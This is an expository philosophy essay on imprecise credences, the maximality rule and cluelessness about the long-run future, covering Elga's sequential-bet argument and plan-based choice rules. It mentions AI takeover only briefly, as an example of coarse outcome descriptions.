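# Imprecise credences and whether they permit plans that avoid influencing the future

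## Imprecise credences, plans, and what it means to avoid influencing the future

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. When the evidence does not single out one probability, some philosophers represent a person's opinion by a set of probabilities and call her credences imprecise. The idea dates back at least to 1854, when George Boole doubted that any number could measure the strength of an expectation. Statisticians, economists and engineers now use versions of it, and over the past decade it has also become part of a debate in ethics about the distant future.

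Anything a person does today may affect people and animals who live thousands or millions of years from now, and the evidence about those effects is thin and conflicting. If the set of reasonable probabilities is wide, then for almost any two acts it may contain some probabilities on which one act does more good and some on which the other does. Some philosophers conclude that a person who cares only about the total good may do either. Even if they are right about single acts, it does not always follow that she may adopt any plan she likes, including a plan of never trying to influence the distant future.

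### Credences and credal sets

The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of a state of the world *s*, and *v*(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking option *a* in that state, then

EV*ₚ*(*a*) = Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s*) · *v*(*a*, *s*).

A raffle ticket that costs £1 and has a 2 per cent chance of winning £100 has an expected value of 0.02 × £100 − £1 = £1. Someone with precise credences has a single probability function *p* that covers every question she might consider. On the standard theory of rational choice, she should take the option with the highest expected value according to *p*.

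If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, a credence of 0.5 in heads seems right. In other cases, it is harder to choose a number. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object is toothpaste? She might say 0.6, but she would struggle to explain why not 0.5 or 0.7. She could choose even odds because she has no idea, but the same reasoning gives one third if she sorts the possibilities into toothpaste, sea creatures and everything else.

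One response is to stop looking for a single number and represent the person's opinion with a set of probability functions, called a credal set or, by many authors, a "representor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens the set to a committee on which each member has a precise opinion about everything, and the believer holds firmly only what all the members agree on. When she learns something, she updates each function on it by conditional probability, and the updated functions make up her new credal set.

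The set can represent a difference that a single number can't. For the well-tested coin, every member assigns heads a probability of about 0.5, while for a coin of wholly unknown bias, the members might together cover everything from 0 to 1. Defenders of precise credences reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records, that a single credence function does represent the difference, because a credence of 0.5 based on a hundred tosses will barely move after one more, while a credence of 0.5 based on ignorance will move a lot. But this difference shows up only in how beliefs change, and it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin to a bet on the unknown one today. Much of what follows depends on the separate question of how far apart the members of a reasonable credal set can be.

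### Maximality

With many probability functions, an option can have many expected values, so the rule "take the option with the highest expected value" no longer identifies an option. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, defends the maximality rule as a plausible replacement. One option dominates another if it has the higher expected value on every member of the credal set. Maximality permits an option if and only if no available alternative dominates it.

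Suppose the onlooker's credences in toothpaste run from 0.2 to 0.8, and the stranger offers her a £5 bet on toothpaste at even money. She can take the bet, take the same bet through a friend who charges £1, or walk away. The expected values at the two ends and the middle of her credal set are these:

| Option | Credence 0.2 | Credence 0.5 | Credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet directly | −£3 | £0 | £3 |
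| Bet through the friend | −£4 | −£1 | £2 |
| Walk away | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Betting directly is better than walking away at 0.8 and worse at 0.2, so neither dominates the other and maximality permits both. Betting through the friend is £1 worse than betting directly on every member of the set, so maximality forbids it. The two bets would seem incomparable if we compared only their ranges, which overlap (−£4 to £2 through the friend, −£3 to £3 directly). But maximality compares options member by member, and one option can be better on every member even when the value of each option varies widely across the set.

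Betting and walking away are not tied, because an extra 50p for taking the bet would break a tie, and here it does not. With the 50p, the bet's expected value ranges from −£2.50 to £3.50, so it is still neither better than walking away on every probability function in the believer's set nor worse on every one. Mogensen counts this in favour of maximality, since the rule does not create a preference unsupported by the believer's opinions. He does not claim that maximality is correct, only that nobody can presently rule it out.

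Under this rule, widening the credal set while holding the options fixed can add permitted options but never remove any. The rule forbids an option only if a single alternative beats it on every member of the set, and an alternative that does so on the wider set also does so on the narrower set within it. An onlooker whose credences in toothpaste ran only from 0.7 to 0.8 would have to take the bet, which would be worth between £2 and £3 to her, but one whose credences run from 0.2 to 0.8 may take it or decline it.

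Adding an option works differently. Suppose the stranger also offers a free pound to anyone who does not bet. Walking away without the pound was permissible before but is now dominated, while betting is still permissible because its expected value is £3 at a credence of 0.8. Widening the credal set could not make leaving the pound permissible again, because leaving it is worse than taking it whatever comes out of the bag, and so has a lower expected value on every probability function.

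### Cluelessness about long-run effects

Cluelessness here means having no grounds to rank options by their total consequences because the ranking differs across members of the credal set. The argument that people are clueless about most of what they do starts from the far-reaching effects of ordinary acts. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), takes the case of someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. Stopping delays both of them, and then other people whose paths they cross, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which child. Everything that child and its descendants do is then among the effects of stopping.

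Greaves denies that these remote effects fade over time or that the good and bad ones cancel out. The number of lives affected grows from one generation to the next, and the sum of many independent effects, each as likely to be good as bad, tends to move away from zero in proportion to the square root of their number. After 10,000 effects of one unit each, the total is on average about 80 units from zero. So nobody is entitled to be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old woman will turn out better, all things considered, than walking on.

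That is not yet a problem for expected value. She has no particular reason to think that stopping rather than walking on would lead to the birth of a tyrant, or that walking on rather than stopping would. If she gives these two possibilities equal credence, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, so the old woman's safe crossing determines which option is better. James Lenman has objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities with no evidence between them deserve equal credence, which notoriously gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. Greaves thinks the principle is much more defensible than Lenman allows, at least in cases like this one, which she calls "simple".

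The cases she calls complex lack this symmetry, because there are definite reasons to expect good long-run effects and definite reasons to expect bad ones, with no agreed way to weigh them. In Mogensen's example, the Against Malaria Foundation buys bed nets at about $4.50 each and, by the estimate he quotes, saves the life of a child under five for roughly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a critically ill child a memorable day. If only these immediate effects counted, it would be easy to choose the Against Malaria Foundation.

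But saving children also affects the size of future populations. Some studies find that parents respond to lower child mortality by having correspondingly fewer children, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. A larger population may strain the natural world, and it may also produce more inventions. Each of these changes would presumably raise or lower the chance of human extinction slightly. Mogensen cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that cutting that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that figure, a reduction of one part in ten thousand trillion is worth as much as saving one life for certain. So if some members of a credal set imply that saving children very slightly raises the chance of extinction, and others that it very slightly lowers it, that difference is enough to outweigh everything known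 about the benefits of bed nets.

Mogensen infers that a reasonable credal set contains at least one member on which Make-A-Wish is the better choice, and that maximality therefore permits giving to it. He concedes he cannot prove this. Nobody has a worked-out theory of which probability functions a body of evidence admits, so the inference rests on an intuition about how poor the evidence is. He also says he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities but lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

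Mogensen's detailed case concerns two charities. To conclude that maximality permits every available act, he needs the same disagreement to hold for every pair of acts, because a single dominating alternative is enough to forbid an act, as the free pound did. He expects the pattern to recur for other work in global health, and he doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future will prove obligatory, since there is even less evidence that they work. This is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. Small, sure advantages like the friend's £1 fee settle comparisons between bets, but they are hard to find once all consequences count, because what happens to the pound also has distant effects.

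### From acts to plans

Giving to the malaria charity this year is an act. A plan is a rule that specifies an act for every piece of information one might receive. For example, one might plan to give to the malaria charity unless the next review finds that mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide, and in that case to give to the hospital. With two possible acts and one report that can be favourable or unfavourable, there are four plans, two of which ignore the report: always do the first act, always do the second, do the first only if the report is favourable and otherwise the second, or do the first only if it is unfavourable and otherwise the second.

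Plans have expected values too. Where *e* stands for a piece of information and π(*e*) for the act that the plan π assigns to it,

EV*ₚ*(π) = Σ*ₑ* *p*(*e*) · EV*ₚ*(π(*e*) | *e*).

A plan's expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of its acts, each calculated given the information that would trigger the act and weighted by the probability of receiving that information. As before, maximality permits a plan if and only if no other available plan has a higher expected value on every probability function in the agent's set.

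How acts compare does not settle how plans compare. Once the report is in, the members may disagree about which act is better. Before it arrives, they may still agree that one way of matching acts to reports beats another, just as they agreed that the friend's fee was a waste while disagreeing about the bet. *The learning trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise says that acts can be incomparable while policies (plans) are not. So a person may do something permissible at every step and still have followed a forbidden plan. Theorists have proposed rules for dynamic choice to prevent this.

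### Three readings of "avoiding influence"

A plan to avoid influencing the long-run future could mean having no effect on it, never aiming to affect it, or not letting one's acts depend on information about what would make it better or worse. Three examples help distinguish these. Ada says nothing whenever someone asks her which causes matter for the far future. Ben works on animal welfare. Chloe spends years studying which policies would make the far future go best but never uses the answer.

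If avoiding influence means having no long-run effects, nobody can carry out a plan that does so, and a choice rule has no such plan to permit or forbid. Greaves's argument applies both to telling a white lie and to not telling it, and both to moving a hand and to keeping it still. Ada's silence leads her colleagues into different conversations, which have different consequences.

If avoiding influence over the far future means not aiming at it, whether Ben, Ada and Chloe avoid it depends on their motives. Ben does if he works for the sake of the animals now on farms, but not if he hopes that better treatment of hens will shift human values for centuries, although his daily work may look the same. Ada does if she would simply rather talk about something else, but if she keeps quiet for fear that bad advice would do lasting damage, she is trying to protect the far future. Chloe does if she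 began her research out of curiosity. If she began it in the hope of using it, she was attempting influence, even if she later gave up.

This is closest to what people ordinarily mean by not trying. From now on, an "abstaining plan" is one under which a person never acts in order to influence the long-run future, whatever they learn. Under an influence-seeking plan, the person does so given at least some information. But maximality takes no account of motives. If two versions of Ben would do the same things given the same information, and their motives make no further difference to what happens, their plans have the same expected value on every member, so the rule must permit both or forbid both.

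Expected value can depend on whether conduct responds to information. On this reading, a plan avoids influence if any two pieces of information that differ only in their bearing on long-run value lead to the same act. Ada doesn't say whether she would respond to such differences. Ben may move from hens to fish when he learns how fish die, but no discovery about the next million years changes what he does. Chloe is harder to classify because her findings determine which paper she reads next, so in that narrow sense she responds to them all the time. She fits the description only if we leave out the research itself. Real information is also hard to fit to this test because it seldom bears on the long run alone. A study showing that bed nets raise birth rates matters to next year's school places as well as to the distant future, and Ben could react to it without considering the distant future.

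Aiming to influence the far future and responding to news about it usually go together, because someone with no interest in shaping that future has little reason to change course on such news. But a person can do one without the other. Suppose Dan gives to asteroid defence every year to protect future generations, and would go on giving whatever he learned. An argument that maximality forbids unresponsive plans would count against Dan as much as against Ada. It would not count against a civil servant who tracks every forecast about the far future only because her job requires it. Arguments against abstaining have to target the lack of response, so they apply to abstaining plans only to the extent that those plans are unresponsive.

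### Where the question comes from

The question about plans arose from *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni 2024), an essay on rationality in general by two AI safety researchers. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that we can't choose norms of belief and decision by asking which of them "win". They say every version of that test either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or measures success by something other than what people ultimately care about. One norm they want to keep as an option is holding imprecise credences, even if it leaves us clueless about our effects on the long-run future. They note that someone with imprecise credences can still avoid sure losses if she compares whole plans, rules out any that are dominated, and picks one of the rest.

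In the LessWrong comments on the essay, a commenter called Lukas took up this last point. He asked whether a clueless person's credences are wide enough to permit plans that, under any plausible update, never involve intentionally acting to influence the future. He suspected that it is much harder to defend the claim that every plan is permissible than the claim that every act is, because there are so many more plans, and he supported this with an example about advising a friend on a donation.

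"Wide enough" is the right phrase because, under maximality, if a credal set permits an abstaining plan, every wider set permits it too. The dispute is therefore about how much imprecision abstaining requires and whether the evidence warrants that much. A credal set would forbid abstaining altogether only if every abstaining plan, Ben's as well as Ada's, had an alternative that beat it on every member of the set. The phrase "under any plausible update" also narrows what counts as an abstaining plan. Someone who works on animal welfare because she is clueless today, but who would turn to the far future if a strong enough clue appeared, is already following an influence-seeking plan.

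## How wide a reasonable credal set can be

How much imprecision the evidence warrants depends on the standard for including a probability function in the credal set. The most permissive standard includes every function compatible with the evidence, but evidence rules out very little. Someone who has eaten ten thousand sandwiches without harm has observed nothing that contradicts a probability function on which the next one will probably kill her. If she has to include that function, then skipping lunch is at least as good as eating it on at least one function in her set, so maximality permits her to skip it.

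A more careful version, which the philosopher Roger White formulated as the Chance Grounding Thesis, says that a person's credences should cover every objective chance that her evidence leaves open. Mogensen rejects it because of a counterexample from another philosopher, James Joyce. Someone randomly draws a coin from an urn of coins that each have a black side and a grey side. For every coin biased towards grey, the urn contains another equally biased towards black. The chance that the drawn coin lands grey could be almost anything, yet the right credence in grey is exactly 0.5 because the opposite biases balance.

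A stricter standard admits a function only if adopting it as one's belief would be no less reasonable than adopting any other member. This excludes a credence of 0.9 in grey. It also excludes the deadly sandwich, since it is more reasonable to expect the next lunch to be harmless, like the last ten thousand. The standard can still leave more than one function. For the next object out of the stranger's bag, neither 0.5 nor 0.6 is the more reasonable credence in toothpaste, so both stay in.

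Even this standard is hard to apply. Mogensen points out that people cannot always know what their evidence is, so someone who knew the correct rule for membership in the credal set might still be unable to tell which credence functions satisfy it. He thinks his intuition about the two charities is common enough that the burden of proof falls on those who deny it.

### The two charities in numbers

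A surprisingly narrow credal set is enough to make the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish incomparable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a donation to the malaria charity does as much immediate good as saving one life, and count the immediate good of giving the same sum to Make-A-Wish as zero. Suppose also that the malaria donation makes the future population either larger or smaller, and that this raises or lowers the chance of extinction by one part in a hundred trillion. On Bostrom's estimate, that change is equivalent to losing or saving 100 lives.

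Let *q* be the credence that the donation makes the population larger, and *r* the credence that a larger population makes extinction more likely and a smaller one makes it less likely. If the two questions are independent, the expected value of the donation, in lives, is

1 − 100 · (2*q* − 1) · (2*r* − 1).

| *q* | *r* | Expected value in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −3 |
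| 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

If both credences run from 0.4 to 0.6 across the set, the donation is worth anything from −3 to 5 lives, and maximality permits giving to either charity. If they run only from 0.46 to 0.54, the malaria charity does better on every member of the set. So the ranking depends on whether 0.6 is a less reasonable credence than 0.54, and the evidence hardly settles that. The studies on child mortality and births conflict and use different methods, and Mogensen finds it difficult to draw firm conclusions from them. If the stakes were higher, with the shift in extinction risk worth 10,000 lives, even the narrow range would give values from −63 to 65, and maximality would again permit giving to either charity.

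### The argument from unawareness

Mogensen's case concerns effects we can name. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, the third post in a series, DiGiovanni (2025) argues for much wider credal sets by also considering effects that nobody has thought of.

He starts from the claim that to justify preferring one act to another based on their total consequences, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence, who could add up all the consequences, would assign it the higher expected value. An impression that the act is good, or a sensible rule of thumb that favors it, justifies the preference only if there is reason to think that the impression or rule tracks the total.

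The next premise is that a coarse enough grasp of the consequences gives no such reason. People think about broad descriptions of the future, each of which covers many complete possible futures of very different value. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. They might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or they might leave humans one per cent of it. One probability function gives these versions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 10, the takeover has an expected value of 2 on the first function and 8 on the second. DiGiovanni thinks choosing one set of weights would be arbitrary.

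The last premise is that our grasp of the consequences is this coarse for every pair of acts. The possibilities a person hasn't considered make up what DiGiovanni calls the catch-all. Those she has considered are a poor guide to it because they aren't an even sample. People who like to act may think more readily of reasons why acting would help, and cautious people of how it could go wrong. Friends, reading and fashion also filter ideas. When a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds learns that her campaign might help hostile AI systems win human sympathy, she ought to revise her view of the risks she still hasn't thought of, but how much is unclear.

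Dividing the future into finer categories does not help much either. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, more than anyone can assess, and each still includes some futures in which the campaign does good and others in which it does harm.

DiGiovanni argues that making a best guess doesn't solve this problem for the far future. He agrees that guesses deserve trust in familiar settings, where people understand how things work or have a long record of success, so nobody needs to worry about the sandwich. But our ideas about improving the far future have a poor record. He borrows an example from Greaves and William MacAskill, in which people in the Middle Ages who cared about the far future might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of hastening the scientific revolution. In his view, a hunch about the total is one more piece of evidence, and a person who can't weigh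 the rest can't weigh the hunch against it either. Having to choose doesn't help, since she can choose without a reason that favours her choice.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which research on controlling AI systems changes the chance of a lasting takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. He acknowledges that he made up the numbers, but argues that nobody has reason to narrow them. Ranges like these show how a credal set can include functions on both sides of zero. They don't show that those functions are equally reasonable, which the stricter standard for membership requires. DiGiovanni treats options as incomparable unless someone can argue for tighter constraints, and his critics reject that default. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a question's difficulty doesn't prove that careful inquiry could never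 support a reasonable judgment about it. Greaves and MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, doubt that a reasonable credal set contains even one function on which spending $100 on reducing the risks of AI saves as few as 0.001 lives in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

### Fragile credences instead of wide sets

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis proposes replacing the set with a single best guess and a judgment about how easily further thought would change it. A credence is resilient if further thought would barely change it, like the credence that helping the old woman across the road will change the distant future for the better. It is fragile if further thought could change it a good deal, like the credence that a larger population raises the risk of extinction. On this view, someone who thinks about the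 population question for five minutes and then donates is mistaken to stop there when she could learn more. If she had only five minutes, she should act on her best guess.

Lewis complains that maximality gives every function in a set a veto. He might say that the chance of rain tomorrow could be 0.05 or 0.7 and still have a rough idea which was more reasonable. He thinks a believer should use that idea. On the stricter standard she does, because she excludes any function that is clearly less reasonable. But a set can't represent slight differences in reasonableness, since each function is either in or out. Lewis adds that people can only dimly tell which functions their own set contains, although one doubtful function may decide whether two options are comparable. He also warns that evidence may fail to narrow a set that starts out wide.

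Lewis supports precise guesses with his forecasting record. In December 2017, a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of most of these countries, and he answered 10 per cent. None scheduled one, and his Brier score was 0.02. The Brier score measures squared error, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. Across all his questions, Lewis scored about 0.23, while the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. He says that someone whose credal set ran from below 0.5 to above it could not have said whether an even-money bet against a referendum was worth taking.

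But an imprecise believer doesn't need a set that wide. Because countries rarely schedule such votes, she might reasonably hold credences from 0.03 to 0.25 and take the bet. It is harder to say whether the far future is enough like politics for the forecasting record to apply to it. Lewis thinks the two differ only in degree. When rumours suggested that Donald Trump was unhappy with his chief of staff, forecasters had no base rate for deciding whether to move their estimate from 10 per cent to 11 or to 67, but they still had to decide. DiGiovanni answers that political forecasts depend on familiar human behaviour, while the value of the far future may depend on things unlike any that people have encountered. Lewis accepts that nobody can check whether the record applies, because no forecast about the very long run has come due. The record is some reason to think hunches are more reliable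 than one might have expected, but it can't show that hunches about population and extinction are accurate enough to distinguish 0.54 from 0.6.

### Giving the edges less power

One can also accept wide sets but change what follows from them. Proposals of this kind came out of the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), held from 17 to 23 August for responses to DiGiovanni's series. The accompanying essay competition drew 76 entries and was judged by Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, who include the main defenders of the position being criticised. Elliott Thornley won with an essay on options that are not best on any member of the set. The judges withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had changed their minds significantly.

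One entrant proposed ignoring a small margin of credences at the edges of a credal set. DiGiovanni admits that these edges are vague. If someone's credence in a claim runs from 0.45 to 0.65, he sees no special reason why it shouldn't run from 0.42 to 0.66. Suppose one option is better than another whenever the credence is above 0.44. Maximality requires that option on the first range but permits either on the second. Ignoring the outer 0.03 at each end of the second range makes that option required again.

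The entrant concedes that nobody can say exactly how much to trim. It is also hard to say what counts as a small margin, because a credal set has no built-in measure of how many of its members lie near the edge. And trimming does little when members near the middle of the set disagree. In the example of the two charities, with credences from 0.4 to 0.6, one would have to remove more than a quarter of each range at both ends to make the malaria charity win on every member. The entrant accepts that many comparisons about the far future would remain indeterminate.

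Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, wants preferences to come in degrees. He imagines an act whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group of beings. Maximality permits doing nothing, because of that nanosecond. On the measure he offers as an illustration, an option that has the higher expected value on every member gets full preference. Otherwise, if *m* is the midpoint of an option's range of expected values and *h* is half the width of that range, the degree to which A is preferable to B is

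(*m*_A − *m*_B) / (*h*_A + *h*_B).

If A ranges from −10 to 30 and B from −5 to 5, the midpoints are 10 and 0, the half-widths are 20 and 5, and the degree of preference for A over B is (10 − 0)/(20 + 5) = 0.4. Vinding defends using the midpoint because it minimizes the largest possible error, although he doesn't insist on this particular rule. For the malaria donation worth between −3 and 5 lives, the degree of preference over Make-A-Wish is 0.25. If the shift in extinction risk were worth 10,000 lives instead of 100, the degree would fall to 0.0025. Unlike under maximality, the immediate good of the nets always makes some difference, but that difference soon becomes very small as the value of the shift grows.

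One of the judges' two main doubts was that the edges of a real credal set may be too vague to support even a graded verdict. If nobody can say whether the lowest value of the malaria donation is −3 or −6, nobody can say whether the midpoint is 1 or −0.5, so nobody can tell which charity the rule favours. Vinding accepts that degrees of preference may be vague too, but expects them to leave far fewer comparisons undecided than maximality does.

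The other doubt was that the rule violates independence, the condition that adding the same background consequences to two options should not change their ranking. Vinding worked out an example himself, with four members and a background worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on them:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
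| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the background, the rule ranks A above B to a degree of 0.5. Adding the background reverses the ranking to the same degree, although it doesn't change the difference between A and B on any member of the credal set. Vinding replies that a choice should perhaps reflect expectations about the total outcome, which the background affects, and that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking. But the background includes everything that neither act affects, such as life in galaxies beyond our reach, and it is hard to see why that should decide between two charities. One judge prefers to take the midpoint of the differences between the options, which is zero here with or without the background. But that rule can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

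### Disagreement about the balance and about direction

The width of a credal set doesn't show what its members disagree about. Sometimes they agree on which considerations count for and against an option but disagree on its overall value. This is imprecision about the balance. Suppose a new trial finds that bed nets also prevent illness in other children, a benefit worth one additional life saved, with no further effect on population. If the malaria donation was worth between −3 and 5 lives, it is now worth between −2 and 6. Maximality still permits giving to either charity, but the trial raises the value of the malaria donation under every member of the set.

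When a credal set is imprecise about direction, its members differ over whether a given finding counts for or against an option. Suppose every member starts with a credence of 0.5 that the nets increase the population. The formula then makes the donation worth exactly one life for every member, so maximality requires donating. Now suppose a large study raises that credence to 0.9. The donation's value falls to −15 lives for a member with a credence of 0.6 that a larger population makes extinction more likely, and rises to 17 for a member with a credence of 0.4, so the study moves the members further apart.

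The same study can favour a project under every member of one reader's credal set but only under some members of another's. DiGiovanni distinguishes doubt about whether a project would bring about its intended outcome from doubt about whether that outcome would be good. A study might find that a project meant to prevent an AI takeover makes one less likely, without side effects. If a takeover is worse than what would otherwise happen under every member of the set, the study counts in the project's favour under all of them. If the humans who would otherwise be in charge are expected to do even worse under some members, the study counts against the project under those members. DiGiovanni thinks that both doubts apply to work on AI safety.

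The arguments about plans depend on which kind of imprecision a person has. If the credence functions in her set differ only about the balance, they may imply different rankings of today's acts but the same response to news, which provides a shared basis for ranking plans. If they differ about direction, giving more to the malaria charity after the population study is better on one function and giving less is better on another, so it is much harder to find a single plan that beats ignoring the study on both.

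## Why a series of permitted acts can be a forbidden plan

Two permitted choices about bets can add up to a forbidden plan. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a person who is offered two bets, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about the weather between the two offers.

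If *p* is her credence in rain, A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and B is worth 25*p* − 10. Elga supposes that her evidence is thin and that her credences run from 0.1 to 0.8. She has four plans:

| Plan | Credence 0.1 | Credence 0.5 | Credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Take A only | $12.50 | $2.50 | −$5 |
| Take B only | −$7.50 | $2.50 | $10 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

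Bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, so maximality permits her to refuse it. Bet B is worth anything from −$7.50 to $10, so she may refuse that too. But if she refuses both, she gets nothing, whereas if she took both, she would win one, lose the other and gain $5 whatever the weather. Refusing both is the only one of the four plans that maximality forbids. Each bet has a positive expected value on some members of her credal set and a negative one on others, but the pair is worth $5 on all of them because *p* cancels out: (15 − 25*p*) + (25*p* − 10) = 5.

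### Elga's argument for precise credences

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this situation will take at least one of the bets. Someone with a precise credence always has reason to, because she expects to gain from A if her credence is below 0.6 and from B if it is above 0.4, and every credence meets at least one of those conditions. Anyone who thinks that a rational person may have imprecise credences therefore needs a rule of choice that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga argues that no acceptable rule does.

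Permissive rules like maximality let her refuse both bets, and some defenders of these rules accept that. Elga cites two of them. Isaac Levi denied that a person has any obligation to choose by the same probability function on both occasions. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General Marshall called anyone who would take neither side of a bet a coward, and replied that he was sure "cowards may be rational". Elga finds this position implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

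A stricter rule would have her bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her range, 0.45, where both bets are worth taking. She would then have to value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga objects that if her evidence is too thin to fix her credence at 0.45, it can't fix her price at $45 either.

One proposal is that when she refuses A, she drops every credence on which the refusal made no sense. That leaves 0.6 to 0.8, so she then takes B. But the same rule would make a person who puts on a rain poncho confident that it will rain, and a person who puts on a suede jacket confident that it won't, though neither has learned anything about the weather.

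The last two proposals leave her beliefs unchanged. On one, she must plan to take B when she refuses A, and must keep to the plan. On the other, each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga answers both with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. He compares a situation where Sally considers B after refusing A with one where she considers B without ever having been offered A. Taking B has the same monetary consequences in both situations, and so does refusing it. Elga concludes that rationality can't demand more of her in one than in the other. If breaking a plan loses her no money, she has no reason to follow a rule against it.

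He infers that perfect rationality requires precise credences. Two people with the same evidence may still have different credences, as long as each person's are precise.

### Replies to Elga

Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the person never faces a choice between taking both bets and refusing both. She can take or refuse A at the first offer, then take or refuse B at the second. Refusing both is surely worse than taking both, but she could obey a ban on surely worse options at each offer and still refuse both. Elga therefore needs a separate principle about sequences, which he supports only by appeal to intuition.

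Chandler also shows that at least one rule for imprecise credences satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's premise, which also assumes that the person knows her own credences, remembers what she chose and is certain that she will choose rationally later. The rule is to take the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. With Elga's numbers, if she refused A, she would also refuse B, since the lowest expected value of B alone is −$7.50. If she took A, she would also take B, since the two bets together guarantee $5 and the lowest expected value of A alone is −$5. She can foresee this at the first offer, so she is choosing between nothing and $5, and she takes A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that this rule escapes his argument, but notes that, oddly, it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant evidence.

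That doesn't rescue maximality, because Chandler proves that maximality violates even the weaker premise. Foresight doesn't help someone who follows maximality, because the rule permits both answers to B and so she can't use it to predict which she will give. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take or refuse B, whatever she does about A. On the member with credence 0.8, refusing A is then worth $5 and taking it is worth nothing. So she may refuse A, and afterwards she may refuse B.

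Sarah Moss gives a different reply. She compares a person with imprecise credences to someone in a moral dilemma, who has to act although her values don't settle what to do. The person with imprecise credences acts by identifying with one precise credence, even though her evidence doesn't single it out. If she identifies with 0.7 throughout, she refuses A and takes B. She can refuse both only by identifying with a credence of at least 0.6 when she considers A and of at most 0.4 when she considers B. Moss thinks people can sometimes change their minds in this way without being irrational. So when refusing both is irrational, the fault Elga sees lies in the change of mind, which imprecise credences don't force on anyone.

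Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2014) likewise argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about sequential choice and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The question is how someone who keeps maximality could make them.

### Choosing by plan

She can apply the rule to plans. Before the first offer, she compares the four rows of the table, discards "refuse both", and picks any of the others. If she picks "B only", she refuses A and then takes B.

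A plan chosen like this never requires her to take an act that is dominated when its time comes. Suppose it did, so that after she learned *e*, another act had a higher expected value than the planned one on every member. She could then have replaced the planned act at *e* with the other one and kept the rest of the plan. Since a plan's expected value is a weighted average over the information she might receive, the revised plan would have had a higher expected value on every member that gives *e* a positive probability. If every member does, the original plan was dominated from the start, and she wouldn't have chosen it. The argument assumes that what she plans to do after *e* doesn't affect how likely *e* is. That assumption is false if, for example, someone can predict her plans and decides what to tell her accordingly.

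The most developed rule of this kind is Dynamic Strong Maximality, which Clifton and DiGiovanni recommend in *Winning isn't enough*. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) for people who can't compare some of their options and whose preferences may also fail to be transitive. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she ranks option A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C.

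Bradley's example is a teacher who marks her pupils in ranges:

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one pupil as better in a subject only if their ranges of marks don't overlap. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is better at maths and their English marks overlap. Bob and Carol rank equal, because each is better in one subject. Ann's and Carol's marks overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. If there is one prize, ordinary maximality lets her give it to Ann or to Carol, since she ranks nobody above either of them. Bradley thinks this treats Bob and Carol inconsistently. Under Strong Maximality, she first eliminates Bob, because she ranks him below Ann. She then eliminates anyone she ranks equal to an eliminated pupil, so she eliminates Carol too. In general, Strong Maximality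 permits an option if and only if no available option is preferred to it or to anything linked to it by a chain of indifference.

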